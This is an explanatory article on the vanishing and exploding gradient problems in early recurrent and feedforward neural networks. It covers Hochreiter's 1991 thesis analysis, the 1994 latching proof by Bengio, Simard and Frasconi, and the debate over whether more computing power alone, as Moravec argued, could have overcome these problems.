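# Vanishing and exploding gradients in the early 1990s, and whether more computing power could have overcome them

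## Neural networks, gradients and the argument about computing power

The vanishing and exploding gradient problems are related difficulties in training artificial neural networks, the programs behind most present-day artificial intelligence (AI). They affect networks that have many layers or must carry information over many time steps. To train such a network, a computer measures the error in its output and works backward, layer by layer, to find how much each connection contributed. The quantity passed backward, the gradient, can shrink exponentially, so that the connections furthest from the output barely change, or grow exponentially, so that they change wildly. Sepp Hochreiter analysed both effects in his 1991 diploma thesis at Munich. Yoshua Bengio, Patrice Simard and Paolo Frasconi, working independently, proved in 1994 that when a network stores information reliably, its gradient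 shrinks as a result.

By the time deep networks learned successfully, computers had become far faster, but researchers had also changed how they built and trained the networks. Whether the extra speed alone would have been enough is partly a question of arithmetic, which starts with a single unit.

### Units, weights and slopes

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, each with a number called its weight. A unit multiplies each incoming value by the weight of the connection it came along, adds up the products and the unit's own constant (the bias), and applies a response function to the total to produce its output. In a layered, or feedforward, network, the input passes through one or more layers of hidden units to the output layer.

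Some tasks are impossible without hidden units. The standard example is exclusive-or, where the output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network that connects inputs directly to outputs cannot compute this, but adding one hidden unit that detects when both inputs are on is enough. The open problem was how to find the weights of such units automatically. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) presented the solution that most later work builds on, now called backpropagation.

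Their method needs a response function with a usable slope. A straight line will not do, because hidden units with a linear response add nothing, and neither will an abrupt on-off threshold, whose slope is zero everywhere except at the jump. Rumelhart and colleagues mostly used the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1:

$$o = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}, \qquad \text{slope} = o(1-o),$$

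where $s$ is the unit's total input and $o$ its output. The slope is greatest at $o = 0.5$, where it equals 0.25. The other common choice at the time was the hyperbolic tangent, or tanh, which has the same shape but runs from −1 to 1. Its slope is $1-o^2$, with a maximum of 1 at $o = 0$. Both curves flatten quickly on either side of the middle:

| Total input | Logistic output | Logistic slope | Tanh output | Tanh slope |
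|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 | 0.964 | 0.071 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.9999 | 0.0002 |

Since weight changes are proportional to the slope of the unit's activation function, a unit's incoming weights change most when its output is near the middle of its range and hardly at all when it is near either end. Rumelhart and colleagues believed that this helped to keep learning stable. In a deep network, the small slopes near the ends of the range are also one of the causes of the vanishing gradient.

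### One step of backpropagation

Training needs a measure of failure. The usual one takes the difference between the target $t$ and the actual output $o$ at each output unit, squares it, adds up the squares and halves the sum: $E = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum (t-o)^2$. This is the training error. The gradient is the list of numbers saying how much $E$ would change if each weight changed slightly, and gradient descent moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error:

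$$\Delta w = -\eta \, \frac{\partial E}{\partial w}.$$

The constant $\eta$ is the learning rate. A small value slows learning, and a large one causes overshooting. Yves Chauvin, a student in Rumelhart's laboratory, trained a network with eight hidden units on exclusive-or. Training took about 450 presentations of the examples at a rate of 0.1 and about 68 at 0.75. Above 0.75, learning became unstable.

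A chain of three logistic units is enough to show how the gradient is calculated. An input of 1 feeds unit A, A feeds B, and B feeds C, which produces the network's output. All three weights start at 1, there are no biases, and the target is 1. In the forward pass, A outputs 0.731, B outputs 0.675 and C outputs 0.663, which is 0.337 below the target.

The backward pass starts at C, where the error signal is the shortfall times the slope of C's response function, 0.337 × 0.224 = 0.0754. B's error signal is C's signal times the weight between them times the slope at B, or 0.0754 × 1 × 0.219 = 0.0165. In the same way, A's signal is 0.0165 × 1 × 0.197 = 0.0033. Each weight then changes by the learning rate times the error signal at its receiving end times the value from its sending end. With a learning rate of 0.5, the weight from B to C rises by 0.0255, the weight from A to B by 0.0060 and the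 weight from the input to A by 0.0016. On the next forward pass the answer is 0.667 instead of 0.663, and the computer repeats the process.

In a wider network a hidden unit feeds several others, and its error signal sums what comes back from all of them:

$$\delta_j = f'(s_j)\sum_k w_{kj}\,\delta_k,$$

where $\delta_j$ is the error signal at unit $j$, $f'(s_j)$ the slope there, and $w_{kj}$ the weight from $j$ to $k$. The backward pass takes about as much computation as the forward pass, so a gradient is cheap to compute even in a deep network. Its size is the trouble. In the chain above the error signal fell to about a twenty-third of its value in just two steps back, and every further layer would multiply it again by a weight and a slope.

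### Why a long memory is a deep network

A recurrent network is one whose units feed back into themselves, so that what happened at one time step can influence the next. In the smallest case a single unit has state $h_t$ at time $t$, receives input $x_t$ through a weight $u$, and receives its own previous state through a weight $w$. Over three steps:

$$h_1 = f(u x_1 + w h_0), \quad h_2 = f(u x_2 + w h_1), \quad h_3 = f(u x_3 + w h_2).$$

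Written out this way, the loop becomes a chain like A, B and C, with one layer per time step, a new input at each layer and the same weight $w$ on every link. Rumelhart and colleagues used this construction to extend their method to recurrent networks, and it works for any finite stretch of time. Training the unrolled network by ordinary backpropagation is called backpropagation through time. Because $w$ appears at every step, its gradient is the sum of the contributions from all the steps. IEEE's *Backpropagation through time* explains this in a summary that credits Paul Werbos with the standard account of 1990. The drawback of the method is the memory needed to store every unit's output at every step until the backward pass reaches it.

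If the right answer at step 3 depends on the input at step 1, the error signal has to cross two links to reach that input. If the input came 100 steps before the answer, the signal has to cross 100 links. A time lag therefore acts like depth in a feedforward network, but it is harder to deal with for two reasons. The designer of a feedforward network can settle for three layers, whereas in a recurrent network the depth depends on the data. The error signal in a recurrent network is also multiplied by the same weight at every link, so a factor slightly too small or too large compounds with nothing to offset it.

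The tests of 1986 could hardly have exposed this. In one, Rumelhart and colleagues trained a recurrent network with 30 hidden units to complete sequences six steps long, and it learned 20 of them in 260 sweeps through the set. When they let the first two items arrive at variable times, which stretched the sequences to eight steps, a network with 60 hidden units needed thousands of sweeps through 136 examples to learn the task. The second task was harder in several ways, so the extra sweeps cannot all be attributed to time lag, but more computation was enough for the network to learn it.

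### Moravec's thesis

The view that computers were simply too weak had by then been in print for a decade. Its most persistent advocate was the roboticist Hans Moravec, who as a student of the AI pioneer John McCarthy had watched a large computer slowly process simple images. Moravec (1976) wrote in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, an essay dated 12 May, that "the enormous shortage of ability to compute is distorting our work." He credited the human nervous system with 40 billion neurons, each able to switch about once a millisecond, and concluded that it was about a million times as fast as his laboratory's PDP-10. He maintained that there were "known brute force solutions to most AI problems" and that only the machines to run them were missing.

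Two decades later, Moravec (1998) wrote in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* that "the arrival of intelligent machines is paced by the growth of computing power." His evidence was historical. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) reported that general computer power grew a hundred thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to an individual AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS (a million instructions per second), because research groups multiplied, money ran short, and each group bought cheaper machines. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. By this account, the networks that failed to learn around 1990 ran on roughly the power AI programs had in 1960. Moravec also linked computing power to learning. Programs for reading printed text relied on hand-built feature detectors when computers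 reached 10 MIPS, and trainable ones appeared once computers passed 100 MIPS. But this is a correlation, and programmers were also improving their methods over the same years.

McCarthy disputed the argument in his reply of May 1976, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*. He doubted that the ideas then current would suffice for human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, and called the claim about known brute-force solutions "simply false", though he allowed that the shortest path might well include Moravec's millionfold increase. His strongest objection was that if brute force could solve vision, Moravec could already demonstrate it, only slowly. By Moravec's own estimates, the existing machine could fully process one large image in 160,000 seconds, a little under two days, and he had already used several times that much computer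 time. The same test applies to neural networks, because a method that only lacks speed should still work on a small problem if the computer runs long enough.

In a second challenge, Hanson (1998) pointed out in *PEER COMMENTARY ON MORAVEC'S PAPER* that the fields in which progress had tracked hardware, such as chess and speech recognition, were the ones many AI researchers had avoided because they looked limited by computing power. Hanson suggested that the limit in other fields might be knowledge. Moravec answered that computer power was "the pacing factor for AI" under current circumstances, but conceded that other bottlenecks would become important in extreme scenarios, such as a few researchers receiving a huge amount of computing power overnight.

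None of this was about gradients, and in the same exchange Moravec remarked that learning schemes more specialised than neural networks seemed much superior for robots. His thesis has two readings, which his writings do not distinguish. On the direct reading, a known method that fails on a slow computer will succeed on a fast one. On the indirect reading, fast computers let researchers try more ideas and so find better methods sooner. In 1976 Moravec expected this to happen once researchers could compare "presently impractical schemes" by experiment. The indirect reading is plausible and hard to refute, but it implies that the methods had to change. The direct reading can be tested on the vanishing gradient.

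The argument about computing power would gain support from any case in which the same network and training method fail with little computation but succeed with much more, provided that the computation needed grows slowly enough with the time lag for hardware to catch up. If it grew in proportion to the lag, a computer a million times faster could handle lags a million times longer. If each extra step of lag instead multiplied the computation by four, the same computer could handle only about ten more steps, and at Moravec's rate of one doubling a year, each further step would take two years of hardware progress. Exponential growth would therefore count heavily against the argument, even though some computer would in principle be fast enough for any given lag. It would also count against the argument if a new method learned what the old one could not, on the same machine and with no more computation.

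### Four ways to spend more and four ways to change the method

Researchers who worked on neural networks at the time tend to blame both slow computers and vanishing gradients. In the 2012 lecture *The ups and downs of back propagation*, Hinton judged that computers had been thousands of times too slow and that the initial weights had typically been too small, so the gradients vanished. Slides from the University of Waterloo give his list with computers "millions of times too slow" and add a badly chosen response function. The two estimates differ by a factor of a thousand, so they are clearly not measurements, and listing the problems does not establish whether fixing one would have made the others harmless.

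"Brute force" here means using more computation without changing the method. The simplest way is to train for more steps. If the error signal reaching an early weight is a thousand times too weak but still pushes it in the right direction, a thousand times as many steps may make up for it. More steps will not help a network that has settled on a poor solution. In one of their two failures on exclusive-or, Rumelhart and colleagues presented each pattern 6,587 times, and further training only made the weights larger.

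More computing power can also be used to train a larger network. Chauvin found that increasing the hidden units from 2 to 32 cut the number of presentations needed to learn exclusive-or from about 245 to about 120. But each presentation involves sixteen times as many hidden units, so the total work on an ordinary serial computer rises roughly eightfold. A wider layer also does not shorten the path the error signal travels.

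Higher numerical precision addresses a narrower problem, the loss of small changes to rounding. In single precision, a common format that stores numbers to about seven digits, adding a billionth to a weight of 1 leaves it exactly 1. Storing more digits preserves the change but does not make it larger.

Random search draws complete sets of weights until one solves the training examples. It sends no error signal backward, so there is no gradient to vanish. The number of guesses it needs depends on how rare the solutions are. If each weight only had to land in the correct half of its range, 10 weights would take about a thousand guesses on average and 100 weights about 10³⁰. Moravec himself observed in 1976 that the search for the best assembly of parts usually grows exponentially with the number of parts, and he recommended building in stages instead.

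Changes to the algorithm fall into four grades, depending on how much of the original they keep. The smallest alters only the starting weights. The second keeps the network but changes the update rule, which converts the gradient into weight changes. The third replaces the response function, which alters what each unit computes and therefore the slopes that multiply the error signal. The largest alters the structure, meaning which units exist and how they connect. Structure mattered even for exclusive-or, where both of the failures in 1986 occurred in the version with two hidden units and no direct connections from input to output.

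How far computation can replace such changes varies, and the 1986 chapter contains examples of both extremes. Rumelhart and colleagues added momentum to their update rule, so that each weight change included about 0.9 of the previous one. Without momentum, and with a smaller learning rate, they reached the same solutions more slowly, so a faster computer would have served just as well. By contrast, if all the weights start equal, the hidden units that feed an output receive identical error signals and always change in step, so the network cannot learn a task that needs them to differ, however long it trains. Small random starting weights remove this obstacle and require almost no computation.

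## Hochreiter's 1991 analysis of how error signals shrink or grow

In his diploma thesis, *Untersuchungen zu dynamischen neuronalen Netzen* ("Investigations of dynamic neural networks"), Hochreiter (1991) tried to explain why recurrent networks took so long to learn to remember anything. He submitted the thesis to the Technical University of Munich on 15 June 1991, with Jürgen Schmidhuber as his supervisor. In one of his examples of tasks that need memory, a network that steers a vehicle through a maze may receive its error only at a dead end, long after the wrong turn. In a network with random weights, he wrote, an input from the distant past has hardly any influence on the present state, so in practice backpropagation does not identify that input as a cause of the error.

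In the second chapter of his thesis, Hochreiter quantified how error signals shrink or grow. He warned that he had not proved every statement exactly and that he mainly wanted to describe and test ideas. But the central derivation is short and correct, apart from a miscount that does not affect the conclusion.

### The error signal as a sum over paths

Suppose an error arises at unit $a$ at time $t$, in a recurrent network of $n$ units that all feed each other. One step earlier, the share of it that reaches unit $b$ is the slope at $b$ times the weight from $b$ to $a$, or $f'(s_b)\,w_{ab}$. Two steps back, the signal can reach $b$ through any of the $n$ units, so the shares that come through each of them add up:

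$$f'(s_b)\sum_{l=1}^{n} w_{lb}\,f'(s_l)\,w_{al}.$$

Every further step brings another choice among $n$ units. After $u$ steps, the error signal at $b$ is the original signal at $a$ multiplied by

$$\sum_{l_1=1}^{n}\cdots\sum_{l_{u-1}=1}^{n}\;\prod_{m=1}^{u} f'\big(s_{l_m}(t-m)\big)\,w_{l_{m-1}l_m}, \qquad l_0=a,\; l_u=b.$$

Each term is the product of the $u$ slopes and $u$ weights along one path through the network. There are $n^{u-1}$ paths, so a network of two units has four over three steps, and one of 16 units has about 4.3 billion over nine steps. Backpropagation avoids computing each path separately by adding up the contributions at each unit, but the formula can be used to estimate the size of the total.

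### What random weights do to the signal

To get an estimate, Hochreiter replaced the individual weights and slopes with averages. He assumed weights spread evenly between $-2\gamma$ and $2\gamma$, so the average absolute weight is $\gamma$. He took the average slope $\beta$ to be 0.22. In many of his experiments the outputs of logistic units stayed between 0.2 and 0.8, and 0.22 is the mean of $o(1-o)$ over that range. The mean over the full range from 0 to 1 is only 1/6, and he noted that unfavourable weights could lower $\beta$.

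On a single path the signal then shrinks by a factor of $\gamma\beta$ per step. Hochreiter started his networks with weights between −0.2 and 0.2, which gives $\gamma = 0.1$ and a factor of 0.022. After one step 2.2% of the signal is left, after two 0.05%, and after three about 0.001%. After nine steps the fraction left is about 10⁻¹⁵.

The other paths add much less than their number suggests, because they partly cancel. A path's contribution is positive if the path has an even number of negative weights and negative if it has an odd number, and Hochreiter treated the two signs as equally likely. The four paths of the two-unit network therefore have 16 equally likely combinations of signs. In two of them, all four paths have the same sign, and the total is four times the size of one path's contribution. In eight, three paths have one sign and the fourth has the other, so the total is twice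 the size of one path's contribution. In the remaining six, the paths cancel completely. On average, the total is 1.5 times the size of one path's contribution.

For a large number of paths $S$ the average comes to about $0.8\sqrt{S}$. The expected size of the signal after $u$ steps is therefore roughly

$$0.8\,(\gamma\beta)^u\, n^{(u-1)/2},$$

and each further step multiplies it by $\gamma\beta\sqrt{n}$. Hochreiter plotted his estimate for $\gamma$ = 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0, with 2 to 16 units and 2 to 9 steps. At nine steps the formula gives these values:

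| Average weight size γ | Factor per step on one path | One path, 9 steps | 2 units, 9 steps | 16 units, 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.022 | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 6.3 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.063 |

The table uses the path count from Hochreiter's 1998 paper, *The Vanishing Gradient Problem During Learning Recurrent Neural Nets and Problem Solutions*. In the thesis, he counted $n^{u+1}$ paths and summed only the cases in which the positive paths prevail. Together, these two errors make the values for 16 units eight times larger but don't change the factor per step.

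Even with 16 units and $\gamma = 1.0$, the signal loses 12% at each step. This estimate is optimistic because, at larger weights, the outputs are often close to 0 or 1, where the slope is well below 0.22. Hochreiter pointed out that his plots ignore this. He also found that $\gamma$ usually grew steadily but very slowly during training.

### Measured signals, and what more paths could do

Hochreiter compared the estimate with signals measured in a small network. Each sequence began with one of two symbols, *a* or *x*, followed by four symbols that were always the same. At the end the network had to output 1 if the sequence had started with *a* and 0 if it had started with *x*. It also had to predict every next symbol along the way. It had a single hidden unit, connected to itself, and these are some of the error signals he recorded there:

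| Weight to output | Weight to itself | Latest step | One step earlier | Two steps earlier | Three steps earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.072 | 0.093 | 8.6 × 10⁻³ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 × 10⁻² | 8.8 × 10⁻³ | 4.4 × 10⁻³ | 2.2 × 10⁻³ |
| 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.6 × 10⁻³ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.0 × 10⁻⁷ |

With the small weights, about 2% of the signal survived each step, very close to the estimate for a single path. With weights of 2.0, the signal halved at each step. But with weights of 5.0, it shrank by a factor of 16 to 24 per step, because the large weights had driven the hidden unit's output close to 0 or 1.

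Learning was correspondingly slow. At a learning rate of 1.0, 14 of 16 networks learned the task, after 200,000 to 3.5 million sequences. When Hochreiter put six symbols in the middle instead of four, none of 16 networks learned it within 5 million sequences at any of the three learning rates he tried. With 20 symbols, all nine runs reached their limits of 1 to 2 million sequences without learning the task.

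Adding units to a network gives the error signal more paths. In 1998 Hochreiter noted that this does not necessarily strengthen the signal, because paths can cancel, but that it does raise the signal's expected size. By the formula above, the expected signal would stop shrinking at about 21 units if $\gamma$ is 1.0, and at about 2,000 units with his starting weights. The second figure is surely too low, because a unit that receives input from 2,000 others will often have a total input far from zero, where its slope is small. A network of 2,000 fully connected units also has 4 million weights, compared with 256 for 16 units, and uses all of them at every time step.

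One result in the thesis suggests that a few more paths can help. For the 20-symbol version, Hochreiter tried networks with two hidden units and with output units that fed back into the network. Three of 18 such networks learned the task, after only 6,000, 9,000 and 24,000 sequences. He attributed this to the additional paths combined with favourable starting weights. Another 20 runs with variations on the setup all failed. Three successes are too few to show how the odds of learning depend on network size, but they show that gradient descent could sometimes learn across the long lag if the starting weights were favourable.

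### When the signal must decay

The estimate depends on averages, so it describes typical networks. An exact condition exists for a single logistic unit connected to itself, because each step back multiplies the error signal by $w\,o(1-o)$. The slope, $o(1-o)$, never exceeds 0.25, so the signal must shrink whenever $w$ is between −4 and 4. A weight above 4 allows the signal to grow, but only while the output is near the middle of its range. With $w = 6$, for example, the signal grows if the output is between about 0.21 and 0.79, and shrinks otherwise.

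This conflicts with memory, as Hochreiter showed for the single unit. To store a bit, the unit needs two attractors, which are output values it returns to after a small disturbance. He showed that with a self-weight of 6 and a bias of −3, they are at roughly 0.07 and 0.93. The slope at either value is 0.066, so each step back multiplies the error signal by 0.39, and less than a ten-thousandth remains after ten steps. Halfway between them the factor is 1.5, but the unit does not stay there. The factor is exactly 1 only at a weight of 4, a bias of −2 and an output of 0.5, where the two stable values have merged into one and the unit can no longer store anything. He concluded that attractors and a constant error signal were contradictory aims.

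Starting with larger weights does not stop error signals from vanishing. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) pointed out in *Long Short-Term Memory* that the slope of the activation function falls toward zero faster than the weight grows. If a logistic unit's only input comes from a unit with output 1, the product of slope and weight is largest at a weight of about 1.5, where it equals 0.22. At a weight of 10 it is less than 0.0005. Some of the large weights would also have the wrong sign, and training would have to bring them back through zero.

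For a whole network they added a condition that the thesis did not have. Write the weights as a matrix $W$, and let $\lVert W\rVert$ be the largest total that any row gives when the sizes of its weights are added up. One step back through the network can then enlarge the error signals by at most $\lVert W\rVert$ times the largest slope, $f'_{\max}$. Repeating this for $u$ steps gives

$$\left|\frac{\partial \delta_b(t-u)}{\partial \delta_a(t)}\right| \;\le\; n\,\big(f'_{\max}\,\lVert W\rVert\big)^u.$$

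The factor $n$ comes from passing from the whole set of signals to a single pair of units. For logistic units $f'_{\max}$ is 0.25. If no weight is larger than $w_{\max}$, then $\lVert W\rVert$ is at most $n\,w_{\max}$, and the bound shrinks exponentially as long as

$$w_{\max} < \frac{4}{n}.$$

With 16 units the threshold is 0.25, so a network with starting weights of up to 0.2 is certain to have a vanishing gradient. The bound falls by only 20% per step, whereas the estimate for the same network is that the signal falls by 91%. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber described the bound as weak and an extreme case. The signal could reach it only if every slope were at its maximum and all paths had the same sign. Weights above $4/n$ guarantee neither decay nor growth.

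### Why recent inputs win

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argue that a higher learning rate does not make up for a weak long-range error signal, because it multiplies long-range and short-range signals by the same number and leaves their ratio unchanged. That ratio matters because the gradient of a recurrent weight adds up the contributions from all time steps. If the error signal is multiplied by 0.022 at each step, the contribution from five steps back is about four million times weaker than the contribution from one step back. The same reasoning applies to longer training, at least until the network has corrected the errors it can from recent inputs and those contributions fade.

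Two results in the thesis fit this explanation. Hochreiter also trained a conventional recurrent network on sequences with ten symbols in the middle, where its only task was to report at the end which symbol had come first. It learned after 50,000 sequences at a learning rate of 1.0 and after 5,000 at a rate of 10, so here a tenfold learning rate did make up for a weak signal. The networks that failed with only six symbols in the middle had to predict every next symbol as well, so at each step they received errors unrelated to the first symbol.

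The comparison is imperfect because he used different training algorithms for the two tasks and did not report how many runs the easier one took. He also described another effect that could have contributed: networks tended to use their recurrent units for the easiest part of a task, such as keeping the many outputs that should be zero close to zero. A unit used this way had an output near 1, where its slope was so small that it changed slowly. The number of steps the signal had to cross was only part of what made the task hard.

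### Exploding signals and number overflow

The opposite problem appeared when Hochreiter kept some weights fixed, a common arrangement in control tasks. One part of a network first learned to imitate the environment, for example how a vehicle responds to steering. The experimenter then froze that part and sent errors back through it to train the part that did the steering. In such networks the adjustable weights often grew too large for the computer to store. A very small learning rate only delayed this.

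Hochreiter traced the cause in networks small enough to calculate by hand. Their units were linear, so their slope was always 1. He used an algorithm that he attributed to Robinson and Fallside and to Williams and Zipser. It computes the gradient forward in time, keeping a running value of how strongly each unit's present output depends on each weight.

In the simplest example, two units feed each other through fixed weights. An effect that enters this loop comes back two steps later, multiplied by the product of the two weights. If the absolute value of that product is greater than 1, the effect grows on each pass. With weights of 2 and 0.75, the product is 1.5, and after 100 time steps the effect is about 640 million times its original size. A learning rate a thousand times smaller makes the resulting weight change a thousand times smaller, but the effect grows by that same factor in another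 34 steps. A number format with a wider range would have postponed the overflow in the same way.

A ring of three units behaves similarly, except that the product of the three weights determines whether the error shrinks or grows. Hochreiter also tried dividing one strong self-connection among several parallel units with weaker ones, but the system becomes unstable as soon as any self-weight exceeds 1 in absolute value. In a fourth example, he traced how earlier errors affect later weight changes. An old error can build up if the self-weight is above 1, but it soon fades if the self-weight is small. He reported similar results for logistic units, whose smaller slopes require larger weights. When he propagated errors back over 32 steps in ordinary recurrent networks on the 20-symbol task, some runs ended in overflow because the recurrent weights had grown too large.

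### Why a product near 1 is hard to reach

Error signals neither decay nor explode when the product of slopes and weights along a path stays close to 1. Hochreiter thought that reaching this state through training would be very difficult and slow, because the effect of any one weight on the output depends on the product of the other weights and slopes along the path. If that product is too large, every update moves the weight so far that it keeps missing its best value, and if it is too small, the weight barely moves.

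The product also changes exponentially as the weights change, so adjusting it takes a very small learning rate. To keep a product over ten steps between one half and two, the factor per step has to stay within about 7% of 1. Over 100 steps, it has to stay within 0.7%. Increasing a recurrent weight by 1% multiplies a product of 100 equal factors by 2.7, even if the slopes do not change. In practice, the slopes change with every new input, so a weight that is right for one sequence can be wrong for the next.

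Experimenters usually began with weights near zero, because extreme values would mostly have to be undone later. This made the problem worse, since the product is tiny when the weights are near zero. Hochreiter did see gradient descent overcome this in several tasks. The recurrent units first developed positive connections to themselves, and once these had grown, a larger error signal reached earlier time steps. But he remarked that building up a weight of 4 takes some time. If the weights are frozen, training cannot adjust the product, so the problem remains.

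### What Hochreiter said about computing time

Hochreiter ran his experiments on Sun Sparc workstations. Some runs took up to a week, on machines where other programs had priority, and he wrote that limited computing time had kept him from comparing algorithms as thoroughly as he wanted. The computing time of the training algorithm he used in several of the comparisons also grows with the fourth power of the number of units, so doubling the number of units makes each time step take sixteen times as long.

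The shortage of computing time affected some of his evidence. For a task built from short symbol sequences joined at random, he trained a conventional recurrent network on 100,000 of these sequences without success. He had time for only two runs on each of two versions, and he conceded that the network might have succeeded with a suitable learning rate and favourable starting weights, though he expected it to be much slower than his own method. For a harder task, with sequences of 40 symbols generated by a small grammar, he made five runs with two, five or ten hidden units and between 75,000 and 750,000 sequences. All failed, and he had no computing time for more. Failures in two or five runs prove little on their own, and a faster machine would have made this part of the thesis more convincing.

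More computing power would have done less about the cause Hochreiter identified. In his closing remarks he attributed both the long learning time and the instability to the way each weight's influence depends on the other weights, a dependence that grows exponentially with how long the network has to store information. He claimed that no known conventional method learns in a realistic time when the relevant inputs lie extremely far apart, though he did not call conventional training impossible. At his starting weights, each additional step of lag weakens the signal on a path about 45-fold, which would be hard to make up for with a faster workstation. He proposed changing the method instead, either by shortening the input sequence or by adding a unit that passes the error signal back at constant strength.

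### Publication in English and the dispute over credit

A diploma thesis in German was unlikely to find many readers. Before an English version of its analysis appeared in a journal, Bengio, Simard and Frasconi published their own account of why gradient-based learning gets harder as dependencies get longer, in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult* (1994). In 1997 Hochreiter and Schmidhuber outlined the central pages of the thesis in English and described the 1994 analysis as "very similar, more recent". A year later Hochreiter gave the derivation in an article of his own and cited both works as earlier contributions. The two groups then wrote a chapter together, *Gradient flow in recurrent nets* (Hochreiter, Bengio, Frasconi and Schmidhuber, 2001).

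The joint chapter did not settle who deserved credit. In *My First Deep Learning System of 1991* (2013), Schmidhuber called vanishing and exploding gradients the "Fundamental Deep Learning Problem" and named Hochreiter as the person who identified and analysed it in 1991. When Yann LeCun, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton published a survey of deep learning in *Nature* in 2015, Schmidhuber responded with *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*. He complained that the three "heavily cite each other" and fail to credit the pioneers of the field. In his view, researchers who unknowingly reinvent something have to say so once they find out. After the three received the 2018 Turing Award, Schmidhuber critiqued the official justification point by point in *Scientific Integrity and the History of Deep Learning* (2022), by which time his complaint extended well beyond the vanishing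 gradient.

Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, by contrast, attribute the discovery of the problem to separate researchers working independently. In *Sequence Modeling*, a chapter of their deep learning textbook, they cite Hochreiter's thesis alongside Bengio's papers. In *Five Months in Munich*, akmaier, a commentator outside both groups, credits the thesis with the analysis and with the idea of using connections of weight 1.0 to keep gradients from vanishing, but warns in the essay's subtitle against "Erasing the Decades That Made It Scale".

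Hochreiter's thesis came almost three years before the paper by Bengio and colleagues, but few people outside Munich could have read it, so independent discovery is entirely plausible. Hochreiter calculated how fast the error signal changes along paths through a network, and showed that a single logistic unit cannot both store information stably and keep its error signal constant. Bengio and colleagues made that conflict the centre of their analysis and proved it for a much wider class of networks.

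## The 1994 proof that reliable memory weakens the gradient

Bengio, Simard and Frasconi started from earlier experiments in which recurrent networks had settled on solutions that used recent inputs and ignored distant ones. Michael Mozer, who worked on similar networks, had also found backpropagation too weak to discover connections across long intervals. Hochreiter had estimated the likely size of an error signal, but Bengio and colleagues began with three things a network needs in order to remember anything. It must be able to store information for any length of time. It must resist noise, meaning input fluctuations that are random or irrelevant to the right answer. And training must be able to find its weights in a reasonable time.

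They called storing a bit long-term "latching" and proved that the usual way of doing it reliably makes training harder as the time lag grows. In *Credit Assignment through Time*, Bengio and Frasconi wrote that either the network stores bits reliably and its gradients vanish exponentially, or gradients can flow backward but the network is unstable and noise can erase what it has stored.

### One unit that holds one bit

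The smallest network that can latch is a single tanh unit connected to itself. Its total input at time $t$ is

$$s_t = w\,\tanh(s_{t-1}) + u_t,$$

where $w$ is the self-weight, $u_t$ is the input from outside and $\tanh(s_t)$ is the unit's output. Suppose that nothing comes in from outside. If $w$ is between 0 and 1, the output moves toward 0 at every step, wherever it started, and the unit forgets. If $w$ is above 1, small outputs grow, because the slope of tanh near 0 is almost 1 and the weight more than makes up the difference. Outputs close to 1 can't keep growing, because the curve flattens there. Somewhere in between is an output that reproduces itself, and since tanh is symmetrical there is a matching negative one. With $w = 2$, an output of 0.10 becomes 0.20, then 0.38, 0.64 and 0.85, and settles at 0.96. An output of −0.10 settles at −0.96. The sign of the output is the stored bit.

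To flip the sign, a steady input has to push against it with more than a certain strength. Bengio and colleagues noted that this threshold rises with the self-weight, and that an input above it must also last long enough, though a stronger input needs fewer steps. For a tanh unit the threshold works out to

$$u^* = \sqrt{w(w-1)} - \operatorname{artanh}\sqrt{1-1/w}.$$

As long as every noisy input stays below $u^*$ in size, the sign survives any number of steps.

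As in Hochreiter's logistic unit, each step back multiplies the error signal by the self-weight times the slope, and at a stable output this product is always below 1. If it were above 1, a small disturbance would grow and the output would not be stable. Larger self-weights protect the bit better and weaken the error signal more:

| Self-weight | Stable outputs | Threshold for flipping the bit | Error signal kept per step | Error signal left after 17 steps |
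|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | ±0.50 | 0.02 | 82% | 0.04 |
| 1.25 | ±0.71 | 0.08 | 62% | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 2 | ±0.96 | 0.53 | 17% | 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 3 | ±0.995 | 1.30 | 3% | 2 × 10⁻²⁶ |

### The minimal experiment

Bengio and colleagues tested this unit on a deliberately simple memory task. A network receives a sequence of $T$ inputs and must classify it into one of two classes at the end. Only the first $L$ inputs carry information about the class, and the rest are random noise around zero. A complete solution needs one part that recognises the class and another that stores the answer.

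They left out the recognising part and made the first $L$ inputs trainable numbers, with a separate set for each class. Gradient descent had to find values that would push the unit's final output to 0.8 for one class and −0.8 for the other. These inputs receive the same error signal that a recognising part would have received. Adjusting the inputs directly is easier than training a network to compute them, so if gradient descent fails here, it will also fail on the complete task.

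The unit started at 0, midway between its two stable states, and the trainable inputs started at small random values. In the first set of runs, the self-weight was also trainable. $L$ was 3 and $T$ was 20, so the unit had to hold the bit through 17 steps of noise. Bengio and colleagues made 18 runs for each combination of starting self-weight and noise variance. Training rarely succeeded when the noise was strong or the starting weight was small. With a starting weight between 0 and 1, the unit's only stable output is 0, so training has to raise the weight above 1 before the unit can hold a bit.

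Next they varied $T$, with the noise variance at 0.2 and the starting weight at 1.25. That weight already gives the unit two stable states, so only the inputs remained to be learned. Training still succeeded less often as the sequences grew longer, and for large $T$ it was extremely difficult to get a run to converge.

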